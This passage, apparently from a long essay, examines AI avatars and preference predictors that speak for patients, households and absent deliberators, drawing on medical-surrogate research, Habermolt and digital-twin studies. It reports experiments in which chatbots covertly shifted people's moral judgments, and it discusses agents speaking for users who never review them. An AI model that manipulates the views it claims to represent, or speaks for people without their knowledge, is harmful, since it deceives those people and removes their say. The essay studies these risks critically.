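Haklidir chose these numbers for illustration, and nobody has calibrated them. Two of the fixed rules are more useful. Consent does not allow further delegation unless the person has said that it does, and an irreversible action always needs fresh consent from a human. The planned Dialogue Jiminy would also have a chain, from a person's sentence to a language model's formal rule, then to an avatar's argument and to what the device does. But the smart home that detects marijuana could not follow the second rule, because a call to the police is hard to take back and asking the parents first would alert them. The parents would therefore have to give any authorisation beforehand, with this kind of case in mind.

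The Odysseus story complicates the demand that people always be able to withdraw their consent. If the crew had untied him when he asked, he would have died. They were justified in refusing because Odysseus himself had ordered them to keep him tied, knowing what that meant, before he heard the song. People may therefore limit their own right of withdrawal in advance, but an avatar's designers may not do it for them.

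### Deciding for patients who cannot decide

Doctors and families act every day for people they cannot ask, and the debate about how they should do so is older and more detailed than any debate about avatars. If a patient has left a clear advance directive, a document stating which treatments they would want, it counts as the patient's own decision. Most people have not written one, so a surrogate applies *substituted judgment*, deciding as the patient would have decided. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) divides this standard into a counterfactual question (what would the patient have chosen, if able to choose?) and a moral claim that the surrogate ought to make the same choice. When the question has no clear answer, the surrogate is supposed to choose whatever best serves the patient's clinical interests (Rid and Wendler, 2014, *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients*).

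Surrogates are not very good at predicting what a patient would choose. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies that compared patients' answers to hypothetical scenarios with their surrogates' predictions. Across 19,526 pairs of answers, the surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them, or if the two had discussed the patient's preferences beforehand.

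Surrogates whom patients choose are no better at predicting their wishes than surrogates assigned by default. This finding is a problem for the view that accuracy is what justifies having surrogates. If a woman appoints her sister, it would be wrong to replace the sister with a stranger who scored higher on a test of predicting her wishes, because she chose her sister. Her authorisation must therefore count for something apart from any accuracy it brings.

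Rid and Wendler propose to help surrogates with a *patient preference predictor*, a statistical model of how treatment preferences vary with people's characteristics. Its developers would ask a representative sample of adults some 110 to 130 questions each. Most would be about the respondents themselves, such as their age, education, religion, health and experience of illness. The rest would cover their goals for care and hypothetical treatments. For each treatment, the survey should describe how burdensome it is, the patient's probable state afterwards, how likely that state is and how long it would last. It should also give the patient's level of cognitive impairment, since surgery is harder on someone with Alzheimer's disease. The model could then estimate, for example, what a 57-year-old woman with a college education would want if she were unconscious after a head injury, with less than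 a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason and communicate again. Doctors and relatives would consult it only when they knew neither what the patient wanted nor which treatment was medically best.

For years the predictor was only a proposal. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025) built the first machine-learning version from 1,811 Swiss people's answers to a survey on health and ageing. It was up to 70.6 per cent accurate, which is close to the figure for surrogates, though the two figures come from different questions put to different people.

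In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) propose predicting a patient's wishes from data about the patient instead of data about similar people. They describe S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. Her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want doctors to continue tube feeding. A predictor based on a survey might find that most young women like her would not want it. Earp and colleagues would instead fine-tune a language model, which means training an existing model further, on material that S produced or that describes her. This could include emails, social media posts, medical records, questionnaires, and her choices in specially designed experiments. If there were too little material, her relatives could answer questions about her. The model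 would predict which treatment she would want, how she would want others to make the decision, and how certain she would be about both.

Whoever builds such a model has to decide which parts of a person's life count most. Earp and colleagues note that developers can give medical records more influence than shopping history by training the model on those records more times. Earp and colleagues would respect a person's request to leave out old posts that no longer reflect their views, but most people will not think to ask.

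In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), a reply to their critics, Earp and colleagues clarify that the model should predict the choice that fits the patient's deeper values, even if fear or weakness of will would have led her to choose differently. They would give intravenous drugs to a patient whose morbid fear of needles had always kept her from accepting them, provided that this fitted her deeper values. Frankfurt and Dworkin would agree with this approach. But someone then has to decide which of a patient's refusals express her values and which express her fears, and she cannot object to the result.

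No one can fully check the prediction, either. The patient may have left no record of her wishes, and she may die. If she recovers, the illness may have changed what she wants. Earp and colleagues conclude that researchers can only compare methods on hypothetical scenarios, or on people who answered shortly before losing capacity. They think this is enough to choose the best method available. For an unconscious patient they are probably right, since her doctors must do something.

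### Is a correct prediction enough?

A predictor can get a represented person's preference right without that person having chosen anything. Benzinger and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, found that German doctors differed widely over tools that predict patients' preferences, and suggest that different ideas of autonomy may be part of the explanation. Prediction seems futile to doctors who see autonomy as sovereignty, the power to weigh the options and decide, although a surrogate's decision should seem equally futile to them. For doctors who see autonomy as authenticity, meaning that decisions fit the patient's own preferences, better predictions are a gain.

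Wendler and other defenders of the predictor rely on this second sense. They argue that a machine can't take a choice away from an unconscious patient, who has none to make, but that she still has an interest in how her life goes, and an accurate prediction makes it more likely to go as she wanted. But in *Personalized patient preference predictors, being-towards-death and human autonomy*, Daus (2025) disputes the claim that more accurate predictions show more respect for a patient's autonomy.

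Wendler's reply seems sound for S, but it does not apply to most of the people whom avatars would represent. The parents in the smart home have not lost the capacity to decide. They are out until the evening, but they could have left instructions, and they can object afterwards. When people can still make choices, a system that only predicts those choices takes them away, even if it predicts well.

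A second objection is that statistics about similar people are the wrong kind of reason. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin compares using the predictor to a lawsuit over a man killed by a blue bus, in which the only evidence against the defendant is that it owns 99 per cent of the town's blue buses. Many legal scholars think that a court should not hold the company liable on that evidence alone. Stephen John imagines an elderly, devout Catholic who regards her religion, but not her age, as a reason for choosing a treatment. If the predictor uses both, it relies on her age, which she would refuse to count. In the strong version of the view that Earp and colleagues attribute to John, people deciding for a patient should use only the reasons, values and evidence that the patient would have used.

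Wendler and other defenders answer that the predictor uses such facts as evidence of what a person wants, not as reasons for treating her a certain way. Being born in the American Midwest might help predict that someone would refuse aggressive treatment, though nobody thinks it is a reason to refuse. Suppose a patient asked her surrogate not to consider her birthplace, but entering it would raise the chance of a correct prediction from 55 to 75 per cent. The defenders hold that respect for her autonomy is a reason to enter it, because autonomy concerns what happens to her, and that the surrogate should weigh her request about the method separately, as a wish.

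The distinction between evidence and reasons is convincing as long as the program only predicts. It helps much less when an avatar argues for people, because the avatar then has to use reasons they would be willing to give. If the household's avatar told the others that families of this income and education usually put privacy first, it would be offering the statistic as the household's reason, and the household might well find that insulting.

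Earp and colleagues expect the personalised version to do better here because it draws on the patient's own writing. In their 2026 reply, they describe a model that cites an old email in which a man, upset that a friend's father could not speak after a stroke, wrote that he would never want to live like that. Relatives can check whether the email exists and decide how much weight it deserves without having to settle whether the model understands it. If the model reached its prediction some other way, the email is still useful evidence about the patient, but it does not explain how the model made the prediction.

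Patients may also not want a machine to predict their preferences. Mainz (2022), in *The Patient preference predictor and the objection from higher-order preferences*, thinks that earlier objections to the predictor had been answered convincingly, but that this one is at least as strong a reason against it as any of them. A patient can have preferences about how others find out what she wants, and might reject a prediction based on her demographic group. Anyone who would hate a program to go through their emails could object to the personalised version in the same way.

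Earp and colleagues respond by making the predictor voluntary and letting people choose which data it may use. Wendler and other defenders agree that a patient's refusal counts against using the predictor. But they again treat the refusal as a wish about the process rather than a matter of autonomy, because they think a surrogate's reasons are not something that happens to the patient. This view seems too narrow. If a program reads a woman's private letters in order to speak for her, that is something that happens to her, whatever treatment she receives.

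When Wendler and colleagues surveyed patients, nearly 80 per cent wanted doctors or relatives to use a predictor if it made surrogates more accurate, and 15 per cent did not want it used at all. Most therefore seem to care more about the result than the method. But an offer to opt out protects those who object only if they hear of it in time. For patients who never expressed a view, Earp and colleagues list four possibilities: ask the relatives for consent, use only public information, go ahead anyway, or do without the prediction. They do not choose between them. An avatar's designers have less excuse for leaving this open, since the people it represents can usually be asked before it goes into use.

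Relational accounts also raise concerns about how predictions affect families. *Patient preference predictors revisited* (2025) argues that the models neglect setting, timing and relationships. Other critics, to whom Earp and colleagues respond, fear that relatives will find it hard to challenge a numerical prediction. Earp and colleagues would let families decline to see the prediction, and they suggest that disagreeing with it could prompt relatives to ask whether they are following the patient's wishes or their own. They also report that only 21.8 per cent of patients still give priority to their family's involvement once they learn that relatives often do not know patients' wishes. That is still a large minority, and for these patients the conversation among relatives is part of what they want.

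### Training a proxy

None of this shows what people want once they have tried such a system. Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, ran four workshops in Singapore on advance care planning, in which people state their wishes for future medical care before they lose the capacity to decide. The 15 participants were aged 41 to 68. Most had experienced serious illness themselves or in their families, and six could not name anyone they would trust to act for them. Each trained a prototype agent, built on the language model GPT-4o, to decide about cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR).

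Participants first told the agent which daily activities and goals of care mattered to them, and how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then went through five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with relatives in disagreement. In each scenario, they recorded their own choice and reasons before the agent recommended for or against CPR and explained why. They then told the agent whether they agreed and what it had missed, and they could change their settings before the next scenario. Nine of the 15 did so at least once. The training was partly simulated, because the agent received only the latest round of answers in its instructions and the underlying model did not change.

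Sim and colleagues report that participants accepted 65 of the agent's 75 recommendations (86.7 per cent), but participants gave these verdicts after reading the agent's explanation. Their own earlier choices matched the recommendation in only 56 cases (75 per cent). A rule that gave everyone the group's most common answer to each scenario would have matched 53 of the 75 earlier choices. The group is small and the rule is derived from the same choices it is tested on, but the workshops provide little evidence that the agent had learned much about individuals.

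In the other nine cases, the agent recommended the opposite of what a participant had just chosen, and the participant then said that the recommendation fitted what they wanted. Sim and colleagues take this as a sign that influence ran both ways. One woman said that she did not know how to speak for herself and that the bot gave her words for what she was feeling. Another participant felt that the bot was training her. If autonomy is a matter of endorsement, these nine recommendations were acceptable, because the participants endorsed them on reflection. Christman would also want to know how they came to endorse them. The participants had come to clarify their values, and they may have deferred to a fluent explanation from a system described to them as their own trainee. Asking them again a few weeks later, without the agent, would have helped to show whether they had, but each workshop was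 a single session.

The participants disagreed about what role the agent should play. Sim and colleagues sort their ideas into four roles: an aid that draws out a person's preferences, an educational tool, a legal proxy, and a proxy whose decisions a human must approve. One woman would have trusted the bot over her doctor, and said it might sometimes be better than relatives who want you to live no matter what. Another participant thought a decision about life support was too painful for a bot to make. Sim and colleagues favour an advocate, which would present the patient's wishes to doctors and family but not make the final decision.

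Some participants' remarks concerned their families. A widow with young children chose CPR in most of the scenarios, although she knew that it seldom works, because she wanted her children to know that everyone had tried. A predictor that considered only her views on her own survival would have predicted her choices wrongly. One man remembered panicking in his mother's last hours and telling the doctor the opposite of what she had wanted, and for him a record of lucid wishes had obvious value. Another participant liked the idea of a companion that would age with her, but she worried about letting it keep learning and preferred the stability of a signed document. People want their representative to keep up with them as they change without departing from what they said, and no setting in the prototype could do both.

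Several participants also set conditions for trusting the bot. One said trust would depend on who owned and ran it. Another said her confidence would depend on how often, how thoroughly and how recently she had tested it. She once caught it recommending CPR after she had refused.

### Conditions for an avatar

The philosophical accounts and the medical cases support five conditions that an avatar should meet if it is to respect the person it represents.

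| Condition | What it requires | Accounts that support it most |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | The person knowingly gives the avatar a mandate with limits | Endorsement, because delegation can be part of a person's own plan; Kantian, because nobody should use a person's voice without their consent |
| Say over content | The person decides which values, reasons and data the avatar uses | Endorsement; relational, because members of a group need a say of their own |
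| Intelligibility | The person can find out what the avatar will argue, and on what grounds | Historical, because people cannot resist an influence they cannot see; Kantian, because it treats them as able to reason |
| Correction | The person can change the avatar's views and dispute what it has said | Endorsement and historical; relational, because people revise their views with others |
| Withdrawal | The person can end the mandate, unless they chose in advance to limit this | Endorsement; relational, because it offers a way out of someone else's control |

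How strictly the conditions apply depends on what the person can still do. S cannot correct or dismiss anyone, so any authorisation or say over content had to come earlier, and her relatives have to do the correcting. A system can meet all five conditions when it represents competent adults who are merely out of reach, and there is seldom a good reason to ask less of it. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, because a system that met all five might still represent people inaccurately or use means that no decent person would choose.

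A rule-based avatar like the household's in the Autonomous Jiminy does best on intelligibility, because people can read its norms and trace a recommendation back to them. The household also has considerable say over the content of its norms, but it can't decide which one gives way when two conflict unless the designers let it rank them.

The avatar does worse on authorisation. By supplying norms, the family tells the system what it believes, but that doesn't mean it has agreed to let the system combine those beliefs with a rival's or use one of them to defeat another. The family would be in a much better position to agree if it had seen a few worked cases before signing up. Its members can correct their norms for future decisions, but the correction cannot change the decision that prompted it.

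The advisor is weakest on withdrawal, because its "off" switch works for all the stakeholders at once. The family cannot retire its own avatar and leave the others running. Individual members have even less control, because they share one avatar. The teenager might reasonably ask for his own, or ask that nobody claim to speak for him. Granting either request would stop the system from misrepresenting him, but it could still call the police.

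## How faithfully do software representatives speak for people?

One can judge how well an avatar represents a person by comparing either what the two say or the outcomes that result. The test that Jarrett and colleagues propose, described earlier, uses only the expected value of the outcome.

### The same outcome in different words

Suppose three neighbours must decide how many days the camera at their shared entrance should keep its recordings. Each names a number, and they adopt the middle one. Ben wants 3 days, Ana wants 7 and Carla wants 30, so the answer is 7. Now suppose Ana is away and sends an avatar instead. It also asks for 7 days, saying that this balances security and privacy, whereas Ana would have complained about neighbours checking when she comes home. The answer is still 7, so the avatar has represented her well. If it had asked for 10 days, the answer would have been 10,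 and it would have represented her badly.

Carla's avatar is harder to judge. If it asks for 60 days instead of 30, it doubles her demand, but the middle number is still 7. A procedure that took the average would reveal the mistake, because the result would rise from about 13 days to about 23. Jarrett and colleagues allow for this in the formal version of their measure, which looks for the worst case across a set of procedures:

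R = max over τ and Q of L(E[Q(ω) | people, τ], E[Q(ω) | representatives, τ])

Here τ is a procedure, ω is the outcome it produces, and Q gives the value of that outcome to each participant. E is the expected value, and L measures how much that expected value differs when representatives replace the participants. L is zero for perfect representatives. It depends on which procedures belong to the set, so an avatar that is faithful enough for a vote may not be for a debate.

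Jarrett and colleagues also considered a stricter standard, under which a representative's contribution must have the same effect as the person's at every step. They prove that only a clone can meet this standard in every conceivable procedure. Their own, more lenient standard suits a vote, but in the Dialogue Jiminy an avatar could leave the outcome unchanged and still put a concession on its stakeholder's record.

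### Replacing people in a discussion

To test the idea, Jarrett and colleagues used data from 1,662 short discussions, each about one political question, such as whether to introduce a universal basic income. The 2,290 participants, all in the United Kingdom, were in groups of three to five. Each participant wrote an opinion, a language model drafted a consensus statement from the opinions, each participant criticised the draft, and the model revised it.

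The model that drafted the statements came from research on the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the full system writes many candidate statements, uses each member's written opinion to predict how that member would rank them, and chooses a winner based on the predicted rankings. The system therefore votes on members' behalf even when they are all present.

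Jarrett and colleagues replaced only the criticism. They trained two language models, one about thirty times larger than the other, to write what a particular person would have written, given the question, the draft and that person's opinion. They tested the models on 330 other discussions with 462 new people. In one published example, about a wealth tax, the participant accepted a compulsory tax but repeated an earlier warning that a severe one would drive the wealthy abroad. The larger model gave the same warning after training. The smaller one wrote that the draft captured the issue well, omitting the participant's only objection.

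When Jarrett and colleagues replaced one participant's criticism, or everyone's, with criticism from the trained models, the revised statements were worth about as much to the people replaced as those based on their own criticism. Models without the training made the statements clearly worse. In a second test, another language model compared the new statements with the originals. Even the weakest representative came within 13 per cent of the best possible score when only one participant was replaced, but the gap grew to 30 per cent when representatives replaced the whole group.

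Jarrett and colleagues suspect that the mediator caused this difference, because it tends to disregard criticism unlike the rest. If so, the test with one participant missing has the same flaw as the neighbours' middle number. A poor representative can pass because the procedure gives little weight even to the person's own words.

The scores also came from a small language model, which predicted how much each participant would agree with each statement. Nobody asked the participants whether the criticism written for them was what they would have said. Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge that human endorsement is the strongest test and that theirs only approximates it. The task was also easier than an avatar's, because each participant had just written an opinion on the same question. The researchers intended the models for simulating discussions, so that designers could improve a procedure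 at less expense before using it with people. They did not recommend the models as substitutes for people who are accountable for decisions.

### Habermolt

In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) describe a public website where AI agents take part in discussions for absent users, who can later inspect and correct what the agents said. They call this AI-delegated deliberation. When they wrote, the site had hosted 140 discussions, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

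An agent first interviews its user and records what it learns in a plain text document, its memory, which it uses in every discussion. The user sets how often the agent looks for new discussions. Each time, it joins the ones for which it rates its memory as sufficient and writes an opinion on the user's behalf without asking them. The user can also send it to a particular discussion, and it then interviews them about that topic before joining.

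Agents may also propose statements for the whole group to adopt. Every agent ranks all the proposals, and the Schulze method selects the winner. For each pair of proposals, the method counts how many agents prefer each one to the other. Majorities can form a cycle, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, so the method also compares chains of majorities. If one majority prefers A to B and another prefers B to C, they form a chain from A to C that is as strong as the smaller majority. A beats C if the strongest chain from A to C is stronger than the strongest chain from C to A.

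People and agents arrive at different times, so the ranking stays open unless someone ends the discussion. When an agent adds a proposal, the site inserts it in the middle of every existing ranking, and each agent can move the proposal the next time it checks the ranking. Until then, the user's ranking includes a position that neither the user nor the agent chose. Users can edit the memory, opinions, rankings and proposals at any time, and the site immediately recalculates the winner.

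Low and colleagues measured how much the opinions in a discussion resembled one another, because they could not measure directly whether the opinions were faithful. They reasoned that agents which drew on their own users should differ at least as much as the users do. A program converts each opinion into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and the similarity of two lists is close to 1 when the opinions mean nearly the same thing.

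| How the opinion came about | Number of opinions | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| The site's agent wrote it from memory, without the user | 766 | 0.745 |
| An agent that the user ran elsewhere submitted it | 107 | 0.747 |
| The site's agent interviewed the user on the topic first | 33 | 0.649 |

In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote without their users began with the same four words, although nearly all of those agents had a substantial memory. The agents that users ran elsewhere presumably relied on a wider range of language models, but their opinions were just as similar. Low and colleagues therefore suspect that language models in general tend to give similar answers on such topics, and that these answers displace what the agent has recorded about its user.

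More information about the user did not help. Agents with longer memories gave opinions slightly more like those of the other agents, with a correlation of 0.15, though the users of the long-memory agents may have been an unusually similar group.

The evidence for topic interviews is limited because only 33 opinions came from them. People who complete an interview on a topic probably care about it more than people who leave it to their agents, so they may already have had more distinctive views. Similarity is also an imperfect measure of unfaithfulness, since people who agree should have agents that agree. But it is unlikely that 36 people would all have chosen the same opening words, and that example alone suggests that many of the agents did not reflect the particular people they represented.

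Low and colleagues also tested whether the winning statements represented the group. Two language models compared each winner, from each agent's point of view, with a statement that a single model had written from all the opinions. They chose the winner in 62 and 93 per cent of the comparisons that gave a consistent verdict. The models judged the statements against the agent's opinion and its record of the user, so if an agent is wrong about its user, the user could reject a statement that matches the agent's opinion perfectly.

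### Corrections that nobody makes

Habermolt relies on its users to catch such misunderstandings, but only 8 of the 91 people for whom the site's agents had submitted an opinion had ever revised one. Low and colleagues had tried to encourage revision with a weekly email that showed users the action their agent was most likely to have got wrong. A language model chose that action by comparing what the agent had done with its memory of the user, so the email might not reveal errors in the memory itself.

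A user who lets an agent join discussions by itself gives it general permission to speak for her without approving any of the opinions it will write. That permission is reasonable because she can correct the agent afterwards. But Low and colleagues point out that users need not even be aware of most of the discussions their agents join. If she does not object to an opinion, she may agree with it or may never have opened the email about it, and the site cannot distinguish the two. The other participants will take the opinion as hers in either case. Her silence is therefore weak evidence that she consents to what the agent said.

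Even when users do correct an opinion, two problems remain. The edit does not show whether the user is correcting the agent or has changed her mind. It usually updates the agent's memory, but it does not change similar opinions the agent has already submitted elsewhere. The user would have to find those herself, and a more useful agent will have submitted more of them.

In *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, an essay about the project, Low and Duys write that they first treated revision as an afterthought but now think it matters most. They argue that if people never return to revise their agent, it stops representing them and reflects the company that built its language model. They suggest that so few people return because nobody checks an agent carefully if the discussion will not change anything. People might check more often when an agent speaks for them about the police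 or a kidney, but the decision may be irreversible by the time they read what it said.

One remedy would be to reverse the default, so that an opinion lapses unless the user confirms it within a few weeks. At the present rate of revision, this might remove most of the opinions on the site. Discussions would be much smaller, but the participants would have seen what their agents said for them.

### Do people repeat their own moral choices?

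People often answer the same moral question differently at different times, though this section has so far treated their answers as a fixed standard for the software. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants made 60 such choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, with the order of the patients and their characteristics shuffled to make the pairs harder to recognise.

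When one patient had a clearly better claim, people almost always chose the same way. On the controversial pairs, they went against their own usual choice about 10 to 18 per cent of the time. One pair set a patient who would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependant and had waited five years against one who would gain 20 years, had no dependants and had waited three. The two also differed in weight and in how much they could work afterwards. Choices split 53 to 47 between them, and the average participant chose the same one 86 per cent of the time. Only 5 of the 52 people in the larger of the two experiments answered all six repeated pairs the same way every time.

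People took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, so carelessness does not seem to explain the inconsistency. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant gave to each characteristic and used the weights to score every patient. Participants changed their answers more often when the two patients' scores were closer. This makes it harder to model a person's moral views, because people are least likely to repeat their answers to close calls. Those answers are also the most informative, since they show where a person's judgment tips from one patient to the other.

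Boerstler and colleagues then fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' choices across all possible pairs of patients. Two models of the same person from different sessions agreed on 79.6 per cent of the pairs, only slightly more than the 73.4 per cent for models of two different people. Some of the disagreement comes from fitting each model to only 60 choices, since even models of an artificial participant that followed a fixed rule agreed only 88.6 per cent of the time.

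*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) confirmed this instability in a larger experiment. It analysed the choices of 404 people over three to five sessions and found that they changed their answers 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair of patients. Models trained on one person's choices had an error rate about 16 percentage points higher for people with the least stable answers than for those with the most stable. For people with the least stable answers, the models also tended to become less accurate as the number of choices between training and testing increased.

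Some participants gradually relied on fewer of the patients' characteristics. Keswani and colleagues suggest that they may have grown tired and taken shortcuts, or may have learned through practice what mattered to them. A representative should follow their earlier, more careful choices in the first case and their later ones in the second. The choices look the same either way, so no model can distinguish between the explanations from choices alone. The researchers conclude that designers also need to ask people for their reasons.

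The participants were laypeople who decided about imaginary patients, and neither experiment lasted longer than about two weeks. Someone whose own smart speaker might report them to the police could have firmer views, or could change those views more after the first report.

### What a set of weights leaves out

Many models of people's moral views, including those built from the Moral Machine, give each characteristic a fixed weight and add up the results. To find out whether people think this way, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 Americans about who should receive a kidney.

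Half of the participants treated at least one patient characteristic in a way that a fixed weight cannot capture. One saw no difference between one dependent child and two, because losing a parent is terrible in either case. A model with a fixed weight would count the second child as much as the first. Others ignored time on the waiting list unless it reached about five years, when they understood that people on dialysis begin to die. Another participant gave waiting time more weight when the patients were otherwise similar, so its weight depended on the patients' other characteristics.

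More flexible models can handle thresholds and combinations, but they are harder to inspect, and people care about the reasoning as well as the answer. One participant worried that an AI would not share their thought process and might rank priorities differently. An avatar that chose the right patient by adding up points for children would justify the choice with an argument the person it represents would reject.

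Six of the 20 participants were unsure of some of their judgments, and a few said that more information about the patients might change their minds. A model trained on their answers would record that a participant chose patient A, but not that the participant was unsure.

### Copies of individuals

Language models can take in much more about a person than a set of weights can, and researchers have tested how closely the models can copy someone. In the best-known attempt, *Generative agent simulations of 1,000 people*, Joon Sung Park and colleagues at Stanford built agents from long interviews with real people. They scored each agent by dividing its accuracy by the person's own consistency when answering the same questions two weeks later. On a general survey of social attitudes, agents built from interviews scored 83 per cent, and agents that also had survey answers scored 86 per cent.

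Agents given only demographic facts, such as age and sex, scored 74 per cent on the same measure. Most of the accuracy therefore comes from those facts, and the interview adds nine points. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports a result of 66 per cent from the same project for games in which people make choices about money, so copying what people do seems harder than copying what they say.

Dividing a program's agreement with a person by her own consistency can also produce scores above 100 per cent when her answers are unstable. Suppose someone chooses patient A 86 per cent of the time, independently on each occasion. Two of her own answers will agree about 76 per cent of the time (0.86² + 0.14²). A program that always chooses A will agree with her 86 per cent of the time and score 0.86/0.76, or about 113 per cent. It predicts her answers better than her own previous answer does because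 it always gives her more common choice. Whether it represents her better depends on whether her inconsistency was noise or a sign that she thought the patients had equal claims.

Other tests use Twin-2K-500, a collection of answers from about 2,000 Americans to more than 500 questions each. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that the basic copies get 71.7 per cent of answers right, which is about 88 per cent of the accuracy people achieve when they answer the same questions again. However, the copies reproduce only about half of the behavioural effects tested. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) argues that asking people more questions does not by itself make a copy faithful. It proposes a method that records which of a person's earlier answers support each prediction, and in which direction. A stakeholder could use this record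 to object, for example, that an answer about tax has no bearing on an organ transplant.

The most recent test, *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), is less encouraging. It examines whether language models can answer personality questionnaires as a particular person would. In many cases, the models' answers stayed close to those of an average person or of the model's own default persona. Their errors were still small overall because most people are close to average, but this failure matters most for people who are not. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, though only for some traits.

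Most of these tests concern attitudes, personality or money, so they are only indirect evidence about moral views. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) reviews which uses of such copies are defensible. It argues that a copy should not be relied on to reproduce differences between people or changes over time, among other things, without specific evidence that it can. An avatar has to handle both. Michael Bernstein, one of Park's colleagues, told Scientific American that a two-hour interview captures nowhere near the whole person, though it seems to give a sense of their attitudes (*I Gave My Personality to an AI Agent. Here’s What Happened Next*).

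Park also thinks that a copy should belong to the person it portrays, as genetic data should. According to Stanford's AI institute, HAI, his team keeps a log showing people how researchers use their agents. Experience with Habermolt suggests that few people will check this log.

### Interviews that change the answer

An interview may also change the views it is supposed to record. Low and Duys describe a Habermolt discussion about banning social media for people under 15. A parent leans towards a ban if the agent asks how worried they are about children's mental health online, but against one if it asks whether the state should decide what teenagers may do online. The agent could record either answer accurately.

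People can also change their minds because someone asks them to explain themselves. Four of the 20 people Keswani and colleagues interviewed did so during the conversation. One first said that a patient's ability to work should not matter, then began using it as a sign of how good the patient's life would be after the transplant. This looks like ordinary reflection, and a representative should follow the new view. But the record would look much the same if leading questions had produced the change.

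In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot could change people's moral judgments. At the University of Hong Kong, 53 young adults rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, on a nine-point scale. They then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot instructed to move their judgment towards the other side of the scale, and four more with a chatbot that kept to subjects unrelated to morality.

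When the first chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and it was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and it was 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings of the acts discussed in the neutral conversations hardly changed. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and equally convincing. Teng and colleagues infer that participants had not noticed the persuasion, but people can notice an argument and still like whoever makes it.

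A weakness of the design is that the chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, and extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle anyway when people repeat them. The neutral conversations are an imperfect comparison because the acts in them started near the middle on average. Teng and colleagues report further checks that rule out drift as the explanation, and the rise on the strict side is large. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) also finds, in two preregistered experiments with random assignment, that language models can influence people's moral inclinations, but it did not examine who is most susceptible.

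An interviewer for an avatar would fall between the two chatbots in the Hong Kong experiment. It would discuss morality, unlike the neutral chatbot, but should not be instructed to persuade. The experiment did not include such a conversation, so it did not measure how much an honest interview changes people's views. It does show that a company could use the interview to change the views it then claims to represent. People might still hold their new views two weeks later, in which case asking them to confirm the record would not reveal the problem.

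A better check would be to interview the same person twice, some weeks apart, with the questions framed differently. If both interviews produced the same view, the avatar could rely on it. If not, the avatar would at least have a record of what the person's answer depends on. This would have taken the parent in the Habermolt discussion a few more minutes.

### What better models could fix

Some of these failures are faults in the software. Better models could stop giving different users the same opening words, learn that a second child makes no difference to someone, and apply a correction to every opinion it affects. They could also detect more reliably when they have too little information to speak for a person. Low and Duys regard this as the technical half of the problem with revision. The other half is making people care enough to come back. A more accurate model may make that harder,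 because people have less reason to check an agent that is usually right.

A model cannot supply a view that the person does not have. If someone chooses one patient for a kidney on Monday and the other on Thursday, an accurate model would predict that she is equally likely to choose either, but the transplant service still has to give the kidney to someone. If her views change over time, only she can say whether the earlier or the later ones should count, and she may not be sure.

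Some other questions have never come up for the people represented, such as which of the smart-speaker household's two norms should give way. A model given every message the family had ever sent might predict an answer, but the family has no view for the prediction to match. The avatar could report that its stakeholders are undecided, but neither the Autonomous Jiminy nor Habermolt gives the other avatars a way to handle that, because the Autonomous Jiminy works only with norms and Habermolt needs a complete ranking from every agent.

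## May an avatar choose its own strategy?

Even an avatar with a perfect record of its stakeholder's views would have to decide which to bring up. Its *strategy* is its plan for what to assert, withhold, challenge or concede to influence the outcome. In the dialogues that Pardo and colleagues propose, an avatar could withhold a norm by never using it.

Choosing a strategy is different from choosing the stakeholder's values. A household's values determine which outcomes it would welcome and which reasons it accepts, while a strategy is a way of getting close to those outcomes in a particular discussion. If the two never overlapped, the household could leave strategy to its avatar and still decide everything that mattered to it. A small change to the smart-speaker example shows how easily they overlap.

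### A norm the avatar keeps to itself

In the original example, the household has norms favouring both privacy and reporting grave threats, and the system advises the speaker to report. Suppose the household puts privacy first, so its avatar withholds the reporting norm. Liao and colleagues do not consider this case, but the outcome follows from their definitions.

At level one, the household accepts its argument for privacy, as before, and all three stakeholders still clash. At level two, one extension obliges the speaker to collect data without permission and the other obliges it to protect privacy. Level three has three extensions: comply with the law and the GDPR; collect data; or comply with the GDPR and protect privacy. At level four, the law outranks both the household and the manufacturer, so the law's argument defeats the arguments for privacy and for data collection. The resulting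 advice is to comply with the law and the GDPR, and it includes nothing about the threat.

The avatar had other options too. The table applies the same definitions to all four, and only the results in the first row come from Liao and colleagues.

| Norms the household's avatar puts forward | Advice if the system stops at the first level without a dilemma | Advice if the system goes on to level four |
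|---|---|---|
| Privacy and reporting | Comply with the law and the GDPR, report the threat | The same |
| Privacy only | Comply with the law and the GDPR | The same |
| Reporting only | Collect data without permission, report the threat | Comply with the law and the GDPR, report the threat |
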